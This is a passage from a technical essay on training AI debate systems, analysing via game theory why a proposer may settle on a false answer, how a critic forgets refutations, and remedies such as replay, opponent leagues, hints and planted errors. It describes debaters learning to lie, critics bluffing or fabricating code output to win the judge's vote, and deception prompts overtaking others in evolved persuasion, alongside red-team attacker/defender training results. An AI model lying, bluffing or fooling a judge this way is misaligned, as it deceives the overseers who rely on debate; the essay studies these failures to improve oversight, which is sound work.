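The average strategy behaves much better than the current one. On average over the 32 steps before the last row of the table, the proposer miscounts 50% of the time and the critic checks the counting 49% of the time. This illustrates a general result about regret, the gap between what a player earned and what its best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. If both players' average regret shrinks to zero in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret shrinks quickly even along the paths that circle forever.

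Other rules can make the final strategies converge, but more slowly than the average strategies when players see only their own rewards. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), the best possible error after *t* rounds shrinks like *t*^(−1/2) for average strategies and like *t*^(−1/3), in expectation, for final ones. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for average strategies and a million for final ones.

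### Does honesty attract learners?

An equilibrium is strict if each player would earn less by changing its strategy in any way. Neither player randomizes in a strict equilibrium, and when noise shifts one player's strategy, the rewards push it back. In a mixed equilibrium, all the strategies a player uses earn the same reward, so the rewards don't correct such shifts.

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, proved that learners using follow the regularised leader won't reliably stay near a non-strict equilibrium and converge to it, even if they start nearby. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, extended this to learners that take finite steps and see only sampled rewards. They also proved the converse, that strict equilibria attract such learners from nearby with probability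 arbitrarily close to 1.

In the letters problem, with the votes assumed earlier, the proposer earns slightly more for the wrong answer, 128, than for the right one, 704, if the critic quibbles, but nothing if the critic replies with "5, 9, 2". In the honest equilibrium, the proposer always answers 704, and the critic would refute 128 if it ever saw it. The proposer would lose its whole reward by switching to 128, but the critic would lose nothing by giving up the refutation, because 128 never comes up. The equilibrium is therefore not strict, even though honesty is a fixed choice for the proposer.

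Honesty is an equilibrium with any critic that would refute 128 at least 6% of the time. The critic's reward is the same in all of these equilibria, and if its refutation rate drifts below 6%, lying again has a higher expected reward than honesty.

The theorems give mixed results for this game. If payoffs are exact, steps are infinitely small and the refutation is on the critic's list, the result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues implies that the proposer ends up answering 704 from any starting point. This counts in favour of debate, since play circled in the two-lies game only because the proposer had no honest answer to give.

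However, a run that has become honest can become dishonest again. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) shows that the sets of fixed choices that attract learners with noisy feedback are those that no player can leave without a loss. The set in which the proposer answers only 704 fails this test, because the proposer gains by leaving it once the critic has drifted into quibbling. Exact learning would make the run honest again, but a critic that learns from samples must first write the refutation again.

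If two wordings of the correct solution earn the same reward, the proposer may drift between them forever without harm, since both are correct. Occasional mistakes by the proposer help, because each one gives the critic a chance to earn reward by refuting it.

### Averaging and optimistic updates

To use the average strategy, a trainer can save many versions of the model and choose one at random at the start of each debate. Averaging the versions' weights would give a different strategy, because a network's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights. The saved versions include bad ones. If 30% of the saved proposers answer 128, the average proposer answers 128 in 30% of debates, and the guarantee is only that this share shrinks as training continues.

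Optimistic updates are meant to make the current strategy converge. A player replaces its current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to guessing how the opponent's strategy will change. In the two-lies game, with the same start and step size, the distance from the even mixture falls from 0.100 to 0.053 in 32 steps, rather than rising to 0.187 as it does without optimistic updates.

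Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the final strategies of the optimistic version of multiplicative weights converge in zero-sum games. A related result in *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) assumes that the equilibrium is unique and that every strategy starts with nonzero probability. The letters game has many honest equilibria, so it violates the first assumption.

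Noise is a bigger obstacle. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) notes that the guarantees for optimistic methods typically assume exact gradients, and that these methods perform worse without them. If the errors in successive gradients are independent, the optimistic combination has five times the variance of a single gradient, and debate gradients are already noisy. Boone and Mertikopoulos also found that optimism does not change which sets of fixed choices attract learners, so it would not make honesty stable in the letters game.

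### Pulling the policy toward a reference

Pulling both players toward a fixed policy can also stop the spiral. In the two-lies game, moving each player 5% of the way back to an even choice at every step shrinks the distance to 0.039 after 32 steps. With a 1% pull, the distance still grows to 0.137.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, developed this idea into magnetic mirror descent. At each step, a player chooses the policy that maximises

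expected reward − α × (divergence from the reference policy) − (1/η) × (divergence from its current policy)

The reference policy is the "magnet", α sets how strongly it pulls, and η is the step size. The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Sokota and colleagues prove that the players' final strategies converge exponentially fast if both players update this way with exact payoffs, rewards are between 0 and 1, and η is no larger than α. With α and η both at 0.1, the divergence from the end point shrinks by at least 1% per step, so it halves within 70 steps. Without the pull, ordinary gradient play is known to cycle or diverge at any step size.

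But the end point is an equilibrium of a game that also rewards staying close to the reference, and it can be far from an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose the reference is a starting model that answers 128 and 704 equally often and refutes 128 once in 100,000 critiques. Assume for simplicity that the critic always quibbles about 704. With α at 0.1, the critic ends up refuting 128 only 7.5% of the time, and the proposer answers 704 in 54% of debates. With α at 0.05, both figures are above 99%. The proposer is so sensitive to α because 7.5% is barely above the 6% refutation rate at which lying stops being the better strategy.

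An obvious answer is to weaken the pull toward the magnet during training, or to move the magnet. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent when either changes. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the method to aligning language models, so the idea is at least practical for them.

### A slow proposer and a fast critic

A trainer could also let the critic learn much faster than the proposer. In the two-lies game, a critic that adapts fully before each proposer update will check the counting every time as long as *p* is above 50%. If each update changes *p* by one percentage point, the proposer moves from 60% to 50% in ten steps and then stays within about a point of 50%. The critic never stops switching between the two checks, but that matters little if the trainer keeps only the proposer's answers, as Kenton and colleagues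 do.

In the letters game, a fast critic would learn to refute 128 before the proposer had moved far towards it. This matches the order of play in the theory of prover-estimator debate. That order is harder to arrange when both roles share one set of weights, because each update to the critic also changes the proposer. If the critic never samples the refutation, learning faster only makes it better at quibbling sooner.

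### What remains true of neural networks

The convergence theorems above do not cover language models. They assume that a player can adjust the probability of each strategy separately, but changing one weight in a network alters the probabilities of many responses at once. Sokota and colleagues give a version of their update for network weights, but their proof requires the game to have a regular shape as a function of those weights, which it generally lacks when the players are neural networks.

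If both debaters had low regret, their average play would still be close to equilibrium, because this result doesn't depend on how a player stores its strategy. But regret compares a critic with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, which may include a refutation the critic never wrote. In that case, a trainer can't calculate the regret without knowing the refutation.

Experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared seven learning methods in 7,000 training runs on five games. One was a version of liar's dice, and the others were forms of noughts and crosses and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has at least about six million situations a player might face, but is small enough to compute exactly how much a perfect opponent could gain against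 a trained player.

Rudolph and colleagues found that three general-purpose methods, PPO, a variant called PPG and magnetic mirror descent, did about equally well in such games, and that none of the four specialised methods beat them. Many researchers had assumed that ordinary policy gradients would circle and that only specialised methods would work. All three general-purpose methods limit the size of each update and reward entropy, and the researchers used a larger entropy bonus than is usual when a model trains alone. They suspect that PPO did badly in earlier studies because it was poorly tuned.

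The paper qualifies this result because four of the five games resemble each other, each specialised approach had only one representative, and early tests suggested that every method was still improving when training stopped after ten million steps. Even so, the result makes it reasonable to start debate training with a well-regularised ordinary method instead of a more elaborate one. It is also consistent with the DeepMind debate runs, in which Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of cycling.

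Exploration is easier in these games than in debate. On a board with nine cells, even a player choosing at random soon tries every legal move, and an entropy bonus keeps the player trying them all. In debate, the same bonus can produce nothing but new wordings of old quibbles.

### A debate experiment with added noise

A debater has far too many possible responses to keep a score for each. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes access to an oracle, a procedure that returns the best response to everything the opponent has done so far.

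An exact oracle isn't enough in general, because any efficient algorithm that relies on one can have regret as large as √*N*, where *N* is the number of possible responses. A smoothed oracle, which adds random noise to each response's total reward before picking the highest, reduces regret to roughly √(*T* ln *N*) over *T* rounds. Without noise, a player that always gives the best response to the past can switch strategies abruptly after a tiny change in the totals, whereas noise makes its probabilities shift gradually. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses, average regret would fall to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

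The experiment that accompanies the theory involved no training. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions, and only the debaters could see the passage. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, over at most five rounds. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. Chen and colleagues imitated the smoothed oracle by adding noise to the probabilities shown to the debaters, sampling the debaters' words more randomly, or both.

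With both changes, the judge picked the right answer more often than in ordinary debates (one-tailed *p* = 0.045). This is weak evidence. The result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three variants. Each question had only one short debate per variant, so the experiment did not test whether regret falls over many rounds. A language model writing more randomly is also a very loose approximation of an oracle that finds the best possible response and then adds noise.

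A more basic limitation is that the theory assumes an oracle that searches every possible response, so it doesn't account for undiscovered refutations. Such an oracle would return "5, 9, 2" the first time it was the best reply, but best-of-N sampling, the practical substitute, can return only the best critique the model has sampled.

### Converging without the refutation

Suppose the critic never samples the "5, 9, 2" argument, so answering 128 keeps earning more than answering 704. If one quibble works slightly better than the others, the answer 128 and that quibble together form a strict equilibrium of the game as sampled. The theorems then guarantee that the false answer is stable, though they could not guarantee this for honesty. Boone and Mertikopoulos show that learners using softmax-type rules approach such an equilibrium at a geometric rate once they are close to it.

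Optimistic updates would not help, because the learning rule is no longer circling, and saved versions of the critic would add only older quibbles. A trainer who measured exploitability using only the critiques sampled so far would get zero, even though the undiscovered refutation would win every vote.

The proofs for learners that see only their own rewards avoid this problem by forcing exploration. In the version Giannou and colleagues analyse, each player occasionally picks a strategy uniformly at random and divides the reward by the probability of picking that strategy, which compensates on average for how rarely it is picked. A refutation with a probability of one in 100,000 would get no credit in nearly every sample and 100,000 times its reward when it did appear. As *The Harder Path* (2026) notes, the variance of such estimates grows without limit as the probability shrinks.

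Uniform exploration works when there are few possible moves. If there are 10³⁰⁰ possible critiques, as estimated earlier, drawing 1% of all samples uniformly would give each critique a probability of 10⁻³⁰² per sample.

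## Remembering how to refute lies that have disappeared

A critic can also lose a refutation that it once used regularly. Suppose it learns to answer 128 with the "5, 9, 2" argument. The proposer now gets no reward for 128 and switches to 704, so the critic gets no more practice at refuting 128. Training continues on thousands of other questions, and those updates change weights that the refutation depends on, so the critic gradually becomes less likely to produce it. This doesn't lower the critic's reward, because 128 never comes up, so honest play alone doesn't maintain the skill. If the proposer later tries 128 again, the answer may win.

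Suppose a lie earns the proposer +1 if the critic misses it and −1 if the critic refutes it, and an honest answer earns 0. If the critic refutes the lie with probability *q*, lying earns (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q* on average, which is more than honesty earns once *q* falls below 50%. If the refutation rate starts at 95% and falls by 1% of its current value at each step, it drops below 50% after 64 steps. With the votes assumed earlier for the letters problem, lying earns more than honesty only when the refutation rate is below about 6%, which takes about 280 steps.

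A lie does more damage the longer the proposer goes without using it before trying it again. After 64 steps without the lie, about half of the critic's replies still contain the refutation, so the critic can relearn it quickly. After 1,000 steps, only one reply in 24,000 does, and a run that then samples 12,800 critiques of the lie has a 41% chance of producing the refutation at least once.

Real forgetting is unlikely to be this regular. A critic that keeps looking for missing cases on other questions will probably still be able to find "5, 9, 2". Refutations that depend on an unusual idea are more likely to be forgotten.

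### Evidence from language models

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) reports that unused skills faded in every training run. The method relied on a language model to follow instructions that training never directly rewarded. As the model trained on other things, it got worse at following them, until its score collapsed to zero. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the collapse, but the extra training this allowed did little to improve final performance. In debate, such a penalty would protect only the starting model's abilities, not refutations the critic learned later.

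The most direct measurement comes from safety training. Yu, Wen and colleagues (*DACE*, 2026) trained one model to provoke unsafe responses and another to resist. They saved attacks that had worked and tried them on the final defender from the same run, which is similar to testing a critic on old lies. In one version, the defender also practised against saved attacks during training, which is called replay.

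| When the attacks were saved | Success against the final defender, no replay | Success with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Around step 100 | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| Around step 200 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Around step 300 | 12.8% | 8.1% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks worked best, as one would expect if the defender was forgetting. But the defender may never have learned to resist some of them. Testing each attack again soon after the defender had time to adapt to it would separate the two explanations. The defender trained with replay had practised on some of the saved attacks, which partly explains its low figures. Each column comes from a single run.

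### Practising against past opponents

A trainer can save versions of the proposer during training and have the critic practise against them. A critic that still sometimes faces 128 has an incentive to remember the refutation. In fictitious play, the classic form of this idea, each player learns the best response to the average of its opponent's past play.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) picks the latest opponent with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses among the older ones with equal probability. Suppose the critic meets an old proposer in half of its debates, and 10 of the 50 saved versions give the false answer 128. The critic then sees the lie in 10% of debates on that question. If there are later 500 saved versions and the other 490 are honest, this falls to 1%.

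Favouring recent opponents makes this dilution worse. *ShuttleArena* (2026) trained players for simulated badminton and switched to a broader mix of old opponents because progress levelled off when it strongly favoured recent ones.

Old critics are useful too, because they can deter the proposer from lying even if the current critic has completely forgotten the refutation. If 10% of the proposer's debates are against old critics, and they refute 128 in 60% of those debates, the proposer faces a 6% refutation rate, which is just enough to make honesty the better strategy in the letters problem. In the +1/−1 example, the refutation rate would need to be 50%, so most of the proposer's opponents would have to be old critics. That would be risky, since old critics can't adapt to the proposer's new tricks.

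### League training

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate pool of opponents. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. They measured forgetting by each player's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. They measured strength by Elo ratings against a separate set of test players.

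| Opponents during training | Lowest win rate against a past version | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 46% | 1,519 |
| All past versions equally | 69% | 1,143 |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 70% | 1,273 |
| Half current version, half hard past versions | 71% | 1,540 |

Ordinary self-play produced a player almost as strong as the best mixture did, so its rating barely reflected how much it had forgotten. A player that practised equally against all past versions forgot less but was much weaker, probably because it spent many games on opponents it could already beat. The mixture produced a strong player that forgot little.

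The program favoured hard opponents by choosing each with probability proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the learner's win rate against that opponent and *p* controls how strongly this favours the hardest. With *p* = 1, a critic that beats one old proposer 95% of the time and another 40% of the time would meet the second 12 times as often as the first.

This works less well for debate if the win rate covers many questions. A critic that has forgotten one refutation out of 500 still beats the old proposer almost as often as before, so the method would hardly respond. A trainer should therefore calculate the win rate separately for each old false answer.

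The full system, called a league, had three kinds of player:

- Main agents played themselves in 35% of games and past players, favouring the hardest, in 50%. The other 15% were against players they could no longer beat and past exploiters.
- Main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and returned to their starting weights after each one joined the league.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat, and sometimes returned to their starting weights too.

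In the simplified experiments, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a plain-language account of the work, reports that fictitious play alone had not produced strong enough players. AlphaStar also imitated human strategies throughout training so that it would not abandon them. A debate trainer could similarly train the current critic to imitate old refutations that someone has checked.

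The league had 12 agents, each training on 32 specialised chips for 44 days, and saved almost 900 players. A full league of large language models would take a great deal of compute. Saving a few past proposers and critics takes much less, though the trainer still has to store and run several sets of weights.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give a general method for choosing among past opponents. Here is how it would work for debate:

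1. Start with at least one proposer and one critic.
2. Play every saved proposer against every saved critic, and record the average rewards in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of saved proposers and a mixture of saved critics.
4. Train a new proposer against the mixture of critics, and a new critic against the mixture of proposers.
5. Save both, extend the table and repeat.

This method is fictitious play if each mixture weights all past versions equally, and an older method called double oracle if the mixtures are an equilibrium of the table.

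Training against an equilibrium mixture can bring back the original problem. Once the table includes a critic that refutes 128, the best mixture of proposers may leave out every version that gives that answer. The next critic would then get no practice at refuting it, even though the older critic is still in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues warn that training against equilibrium mixtures can leave a player unprepared for situations those mixtures never reach, so they give every saved player at least a small probability.

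With 50 saved versions of each role, the table has 2,500 pairings. Filling it would take four million votes, at 200 debates per pairing and eight votes per debate. New players may also have to relearn basic skills if they start from scratch. The method also needs separate copies of the debaters, whereas ordinary self-play can use one set of weights.

### Replaying old lies

Storing old false answers takes less space than storing whole proposers. At each step, the trainer can show the critic a few of these answers, sample several critiques of each and reward the ones the judge prefers. The proposer doesn't have to write anything new, and only the critic learns from these debates.

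How often a lie must be replayed depends on how much the critic relearns each time. In the +1/−1 example, suppose each replay closes 20% of the gap between the critic's current refutation rate and 100%. Replaying the lie every 18 steps keeps the rate just above 50%, but replaying it every 19 steps does not. With 32 replays per step, the critic could therefore keep up with about 576 unrelated lies. With 4,000 lies, each would be replayed only every 125 steps, too rarely to keep the rate above 50%.

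Yu and colleagues also saved up to 4,000 attacks and replayed 32 per step. They estimated how often each attack still worked, giving older results less weight, and favoured attacks that looked dangerous or that they had tested too little, rather than taking them in turn. Replay required generating about 50% more responses when training the defender, or 25% more per round of training.

Replay helped more when the attacks were varied. Adding it to a simpler method reduced the success rate of separate test attacks only from 19.8% to 17.8%, while removing it from the full method, which also rewarded variety, raised the rate from 6.8% to 16.0%. Replay can only preserve the critic's ability to refute lies the proposer has already told.

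*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), another method for safety training, saves cases in which the attacker or defender did badly. A debate trainer should also save lies that the critic currently refutes well, because the critic could forget how to refute them without practice.

The larger difficulty is that the trainer often doesn't know which answers are lies. If the trainer stores every answer that once lost a debate, some will be correct answers that lost to a bluff, and replaying them teaches the critic to bluff. It is safer to store answers from practice questions with known solutions, or refutations that a person has checked.

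### Separate weights for the two roles

When the proposer and critic share weights, learning to write better solutions can damage the critic's ability to refute old ones. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the roles may interfere with each other, but note that separate weights would double the memory needed. Separate weights would remove this source of forgetting, but the critic's own training on other questions could still erode an unused refutation, and the critic would no longer benefit directly from what the proposer learns about solving problems. Replay is probably better to try first.

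### Playing saved versions against each other

A trainer can detect forgetting by playing late critics against early proposers. The following invented results show the critic's share of the votes on the letters problem.

| | Critic from 25% of the way through training | Critic from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer from 20%, answering 128 | 95% | 30% |
| Proposer from 60%, answering 704 | 10% | 10% |

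Only a match between the later critic and the earlier proposer would show that the critic has forgotten the refutation. Matches between versions from nearly the same point in training would miss this, because the critic at 60% of training would meet only honest proposers.

This limits what the DeepMind comparison described earlier can show. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling, but they played each version only against opponents from the same point in training and from 5% of the run earlier or later. If a lie disappeared 20% of the way through the run and the critic forgot its refutation by 60%, none of these pairings would reveal the forgetting. Detecting it would require pairing the later critic with a proposer from early enough in the run to still tell the lie.

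The steady accuracy in those runs is some evidence against widespread forgetting, since accuracy would probably have fallen if many lies had returned. A few could still have returned without changing the average much, especially if the proposer was improving on other questions.

In *GPT-Red*, a safety training project at OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained attacking and defending models together. In a smaller controlled experiment, they tested attackers from different stages of training against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, so there was little sign that they had forgotten how to beat old opponents. However, a later attacker may have forgotten the old method and beat an early defender with a new one.

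Yu and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from across their full method's training run against each other. Attackers from earlier rounds succeeded against later defenders at most 1.88% of the time, while the saved attacks in the earlier table succeeded 7% to 8% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different prompts and the saved attacks had already worked before. Still, they show why a trainer should test particular old lies as well as measure average win rates.

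A useful test for debate might take 200 false answers from early in training, each with the refutation that the critic wrote at the time. Ten critics saved during training could each write 16 critiques of every answer, for a total of 32,000. Someone would need to check a sample of these critiques, because a late critic might still win by bluffing after it has forgotten the refutation. The trainer should keep the 200 answers out of replay, so that the test doesn't just measure practice on them.

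If a late critic has forgotten a lot, returning to an earlier version may work better than continuing to train the late one. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a language model trained on programming problems improved and then collapsed. Training its best saved version for another 20 steps produced a model that solved 81% of problems on the first attempt, while training the collapsed version produced one that solved none. A debate trainer could test saved critics on the old false answers to choose which one to restore, but would also have to check that it can refute the proposer's newer ones.

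## Widening the search for refutations

Replaying old lies preserves refutations the critic has already learned, but it can't supply new ones. To get new ones, a trainer has to make the critic search harder, bring in arguments from another source, or reward progress that the final verdict doesn't reflect.

### More critiques of each answer

The simplest method is to sample more critiques from the same model, which takes compute in proportion to the number of samples. This works if the refutation is rare but possible for the model to find, and helps much less if the model makes the same mistake nearly every time. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on deciding whether short modules of hardware code met their specifications. When three of the models reviewed each module five times, all five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, and taking the majority verdict never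 improved accuracy. This is only indirect evidence about critiques, because a majority vote discards a rare correct objection.

Sampling more critiques also uncovers more ways to fool the judge. Suppose 1 critique in 1,000 contains the refutation, 1 in 5,000 contains a bluff that the judge scores even higher, and the critic submits the highest-scoring critique.

| Critiques sampled | Chance of submitting the refutation |
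|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 14% |

A pool of 10,000 almost certainly contains the refutation, but it also has an 86% chance of containing the bluff. A very wide search is therefore safe only if a person or a program, rather than the judge, picks the winner.

Tree search builds a critique piece by piece and drops weak beginnings early. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, forced a code-reviewing critic to quote a passage of the program before each comment. They sampled four continuations of each critique, kept the two that a reward model rated highest, and forced another quotation. Four rounds of this produced 28 critiques. The forced quotations can direct the critic to passages it would otherwise skip. To choose the final critique, they added a bonus for each quoted passage to the reward model's score. With a larger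 bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. A debate critic with a 100-word limit would have room for only one or two of these comments, so it would still need a way to choose among them.

When every branch of a solver's search ends in a wrong answer, the method in *CATPO* (2026) returns to the earliest point where all continuations fail, has the model explain the mistake there, and samples new continuations. A critic that had tried leaving letters 2 and 5 in the pile with letter 9 on top, and found no missing order, could similarly examine the assumptions behind that attempt. The method trains solvers, so any benefit to critics is speculative.

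### Thinking first and running code

A critic should reason before it gives its verdict. Mahmud found that asking three models for the reason before the verdict, and telling them to trace the logic step by step, raised their accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules. The tracing instruction had no effect when the verdict came first. Extended thinking made no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5, which was already right 97.4% of the time. A private scratchpad is therefore probably worth adding to a critic that lacks one, as Arcadia Alignment's did, but longer reasoning may add little on easy material.

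Running code can help much more. Over the whole day, the secretary in the letters problem could type the nine letters in 4,862 orders. A short program can list them all, cut each one at every point after letter 8, and count the different endings. It finds 704, including "5, 9, 2". The critic doesn't need to realize that letter 9 may arrive late, because the program tries every arrival time.

The trainer has to run a sandbox for the code, and each critique takes longer. The critic could also repeat the solution's mistake in its program, by always putting letter 9 on the pile before lunch, and wrongly confirm the answer 128. The critic should give the judge the missing order itself, because a critic that wins by reporting program output the judge can't see will soon learn to make the output up.

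### Critics from other model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, having them check their own and one another's solutions. It calculated how much a solver's accuracy would rise if it kept trying until the checker approved. Models gained least from checking themselves, slightly more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in another family. Stronger models were more likely to wrongly approve solutions from their own family. This is a concern for self-play with shared weights, but these checkers had no training as critics and only gave verdicts, while a debate critic earns reward for distrusting the solution.

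Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, counted how many of 150 planted errors reviewers found in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by a fresh session of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52%, which was not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come mostly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another family, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

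The numbers are also uncertain. Song could not check the Claude records against raw output and used one of the better combinations of runs. An automatic matcher compared the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. Many of the Claude reviews were in English, so the matcher may have undercounted what Claude found.

Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A second model family may therefore help less with each generation, so a trainer should measure how many new refutations it adds.

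Training a critic from another model family requires a second set of weights, and if the model is closed, training it may not be possible. It takes less compute to sample the other model only on answers the main critic has failed to refute, and to use any refutations it finds as hints.

### Hints that training later removes

A trainer who knows the refutation for a practice question can show the critic how it begins. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this for solvers in *POPE*. They chose mathematics problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and gave the model the opening of a human-written solution as a hint. Where possible, they used the shortest opening that led to at least one success. Half of the training prompts for these problems included the hint. They then tested the model on the same problems without hints.

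| Training | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| Hard problems | 32.9% |
| Hard problems, half with hints | 42.5% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 25.1% |
| The same mixture, with hints | 36.4% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 12.4% |

Adding easy problems made the model worse at the hard ones, because training concentrated on problems where it already earned reward. This is evidence against the hope that habits learned on easier questions will carry over to harder ones on their own. In a smaller test with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem did less harm than an unrelated one, so the choice of practice questions matters. Entropy bonuses also didn't help with the hard problems.

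For the 128 solution, the hint might be "Consider when letter 9 reaches the pile". If the critic then writes "5, 9, 2" and wins, training reinforces the rest of the argument. The critic still has to learn to raise the question itself, so it also needs practice without the hint. Qu and colleagues found that transfer from hinted to unhinted problems depends on letting the model restate the hint in its own words. When they told it to continue without repeating anything, it solved more problems with hints and fewer without them.

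Models can write some of the hints. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model condenses a reference solution into a hint that leaves out the answer. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) uses general strategies as hints instead. In that paper, randomly chosen hints raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 55.7% to 59.8%, while the top-ranked hints gave 55.2%. Variety seems to have mattered more than using the top-ranked strategy.

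These experiments trained solvers. The closest example for critics is *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), in which the critic sees a correct solution during training and lists up to five places where the first error in a wrong solution may be. Debate trainers could do the same on practice questions, but a critic that always sees the correct solution may learn to compare two texts instead of looking for flaws.

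### Evolving a population of strategies

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved prompts without changing the model's weights. Their method, DebateQD, is a quality-diversity algorithm, which searches for good solutions of several kinds instead of a single best one. They started with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception, and deliberately inept persuasion. The prompts included "You use logical deduction to win debates" and "Your father just died yesterday".

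1. Two copies of a model, each with a different prompt, debate a question about a short story before a judge that can't read it.
2. Each pair of prompts debates in four arrangements, so that each defends both the right and the wrong answer, and speaks both first and second.
3. The results give every prompt an Elo rating, and the worse half of each family drops out. In the inept family, the better half drops out.
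4. A language model writes new variants of the survivors, and the tournament repeats for 20 generations.

Prompts compete for survival only within their own family, so a successful family can't crowd out the others. Reedi and colleagues compared the evolved prompts with an equal number that a model wrote without selection. Without the inept family, the evolved prompts averaged a rating of 544, compared with 412 for the unselected ones. They were also more varied, with an average distance between embeddings of 0.366, compared with 0.296.

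The study's main claim is that prompts evolved to persuade generalize better than those in a second, truth-seeking version, which evolved to help the judge find the right answer. The persuasion prompts had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy in 83% of conditions, by up to 13.9 percentage points. However, some of those conditions used only three questions, and with 100 questions and the 32-billion-parameter model, the truth-seeking version had a slight advantage.

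None of this shows that the method finds refutations. The study measured variety in the prompts rather than in the arguments, and fixing the families in advance guarantees some variety. Ratings correlated strongly with judge accuracy in one run (r = 0.89), but the inept family, bred to lose, probably explains much of that. In another run, rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two, as one would expect when the judge alone decides which strategies survive.

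For critics, it would make more sense to use families of flaws, such as missing cases, double counting, and formulas used outside their range. The "missing cases" family would then keep its places even when quibbles were winning. The method needs no weight updates, but it needs a full tournament in every generation. A trainer should also count a win only when someone or something has confirmed the flaw.

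### Planted errors

A trainer who plants an error knows where it is and can give the critic partial credit for pointing to the right step, even if the judge isn't persuaded.

The idea grew out of two OpenAI projects. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to imitate human critiques of summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. But the models seemed to detect flaws that they did not describe, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Kenton and colleagues' critic, which was better at classifying solutions than at winning debates, may have had the same problem.

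Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic on code with known bugs. Contractors put subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model for the new critic, CriticGPT. It caught many more planted bugs than contractors reviewing the same code. On natural errors, raters preferred critiques written by models to human ones in 63% of cases. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for. The method is labor-intensive, since contractors took a median of about 50 minutes just to review one program.

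Both projects are now mainly of historical interest. In Mahmud's benchmark, 11 of 12 off-the-shelf models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. Across all 12, rejections of correct modules outnumbered missed bugs by 5.5 to 1, so false objections are now the bigger problem on short pieces of code. Newer work often trains critics for a particular job. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), for example, trains small critics to imitate a stronger critic so that they can guide large coding agents.

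Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud tested 12 models on both kinds of bug in the same 42 hardware designs. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, perhaps because a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol.

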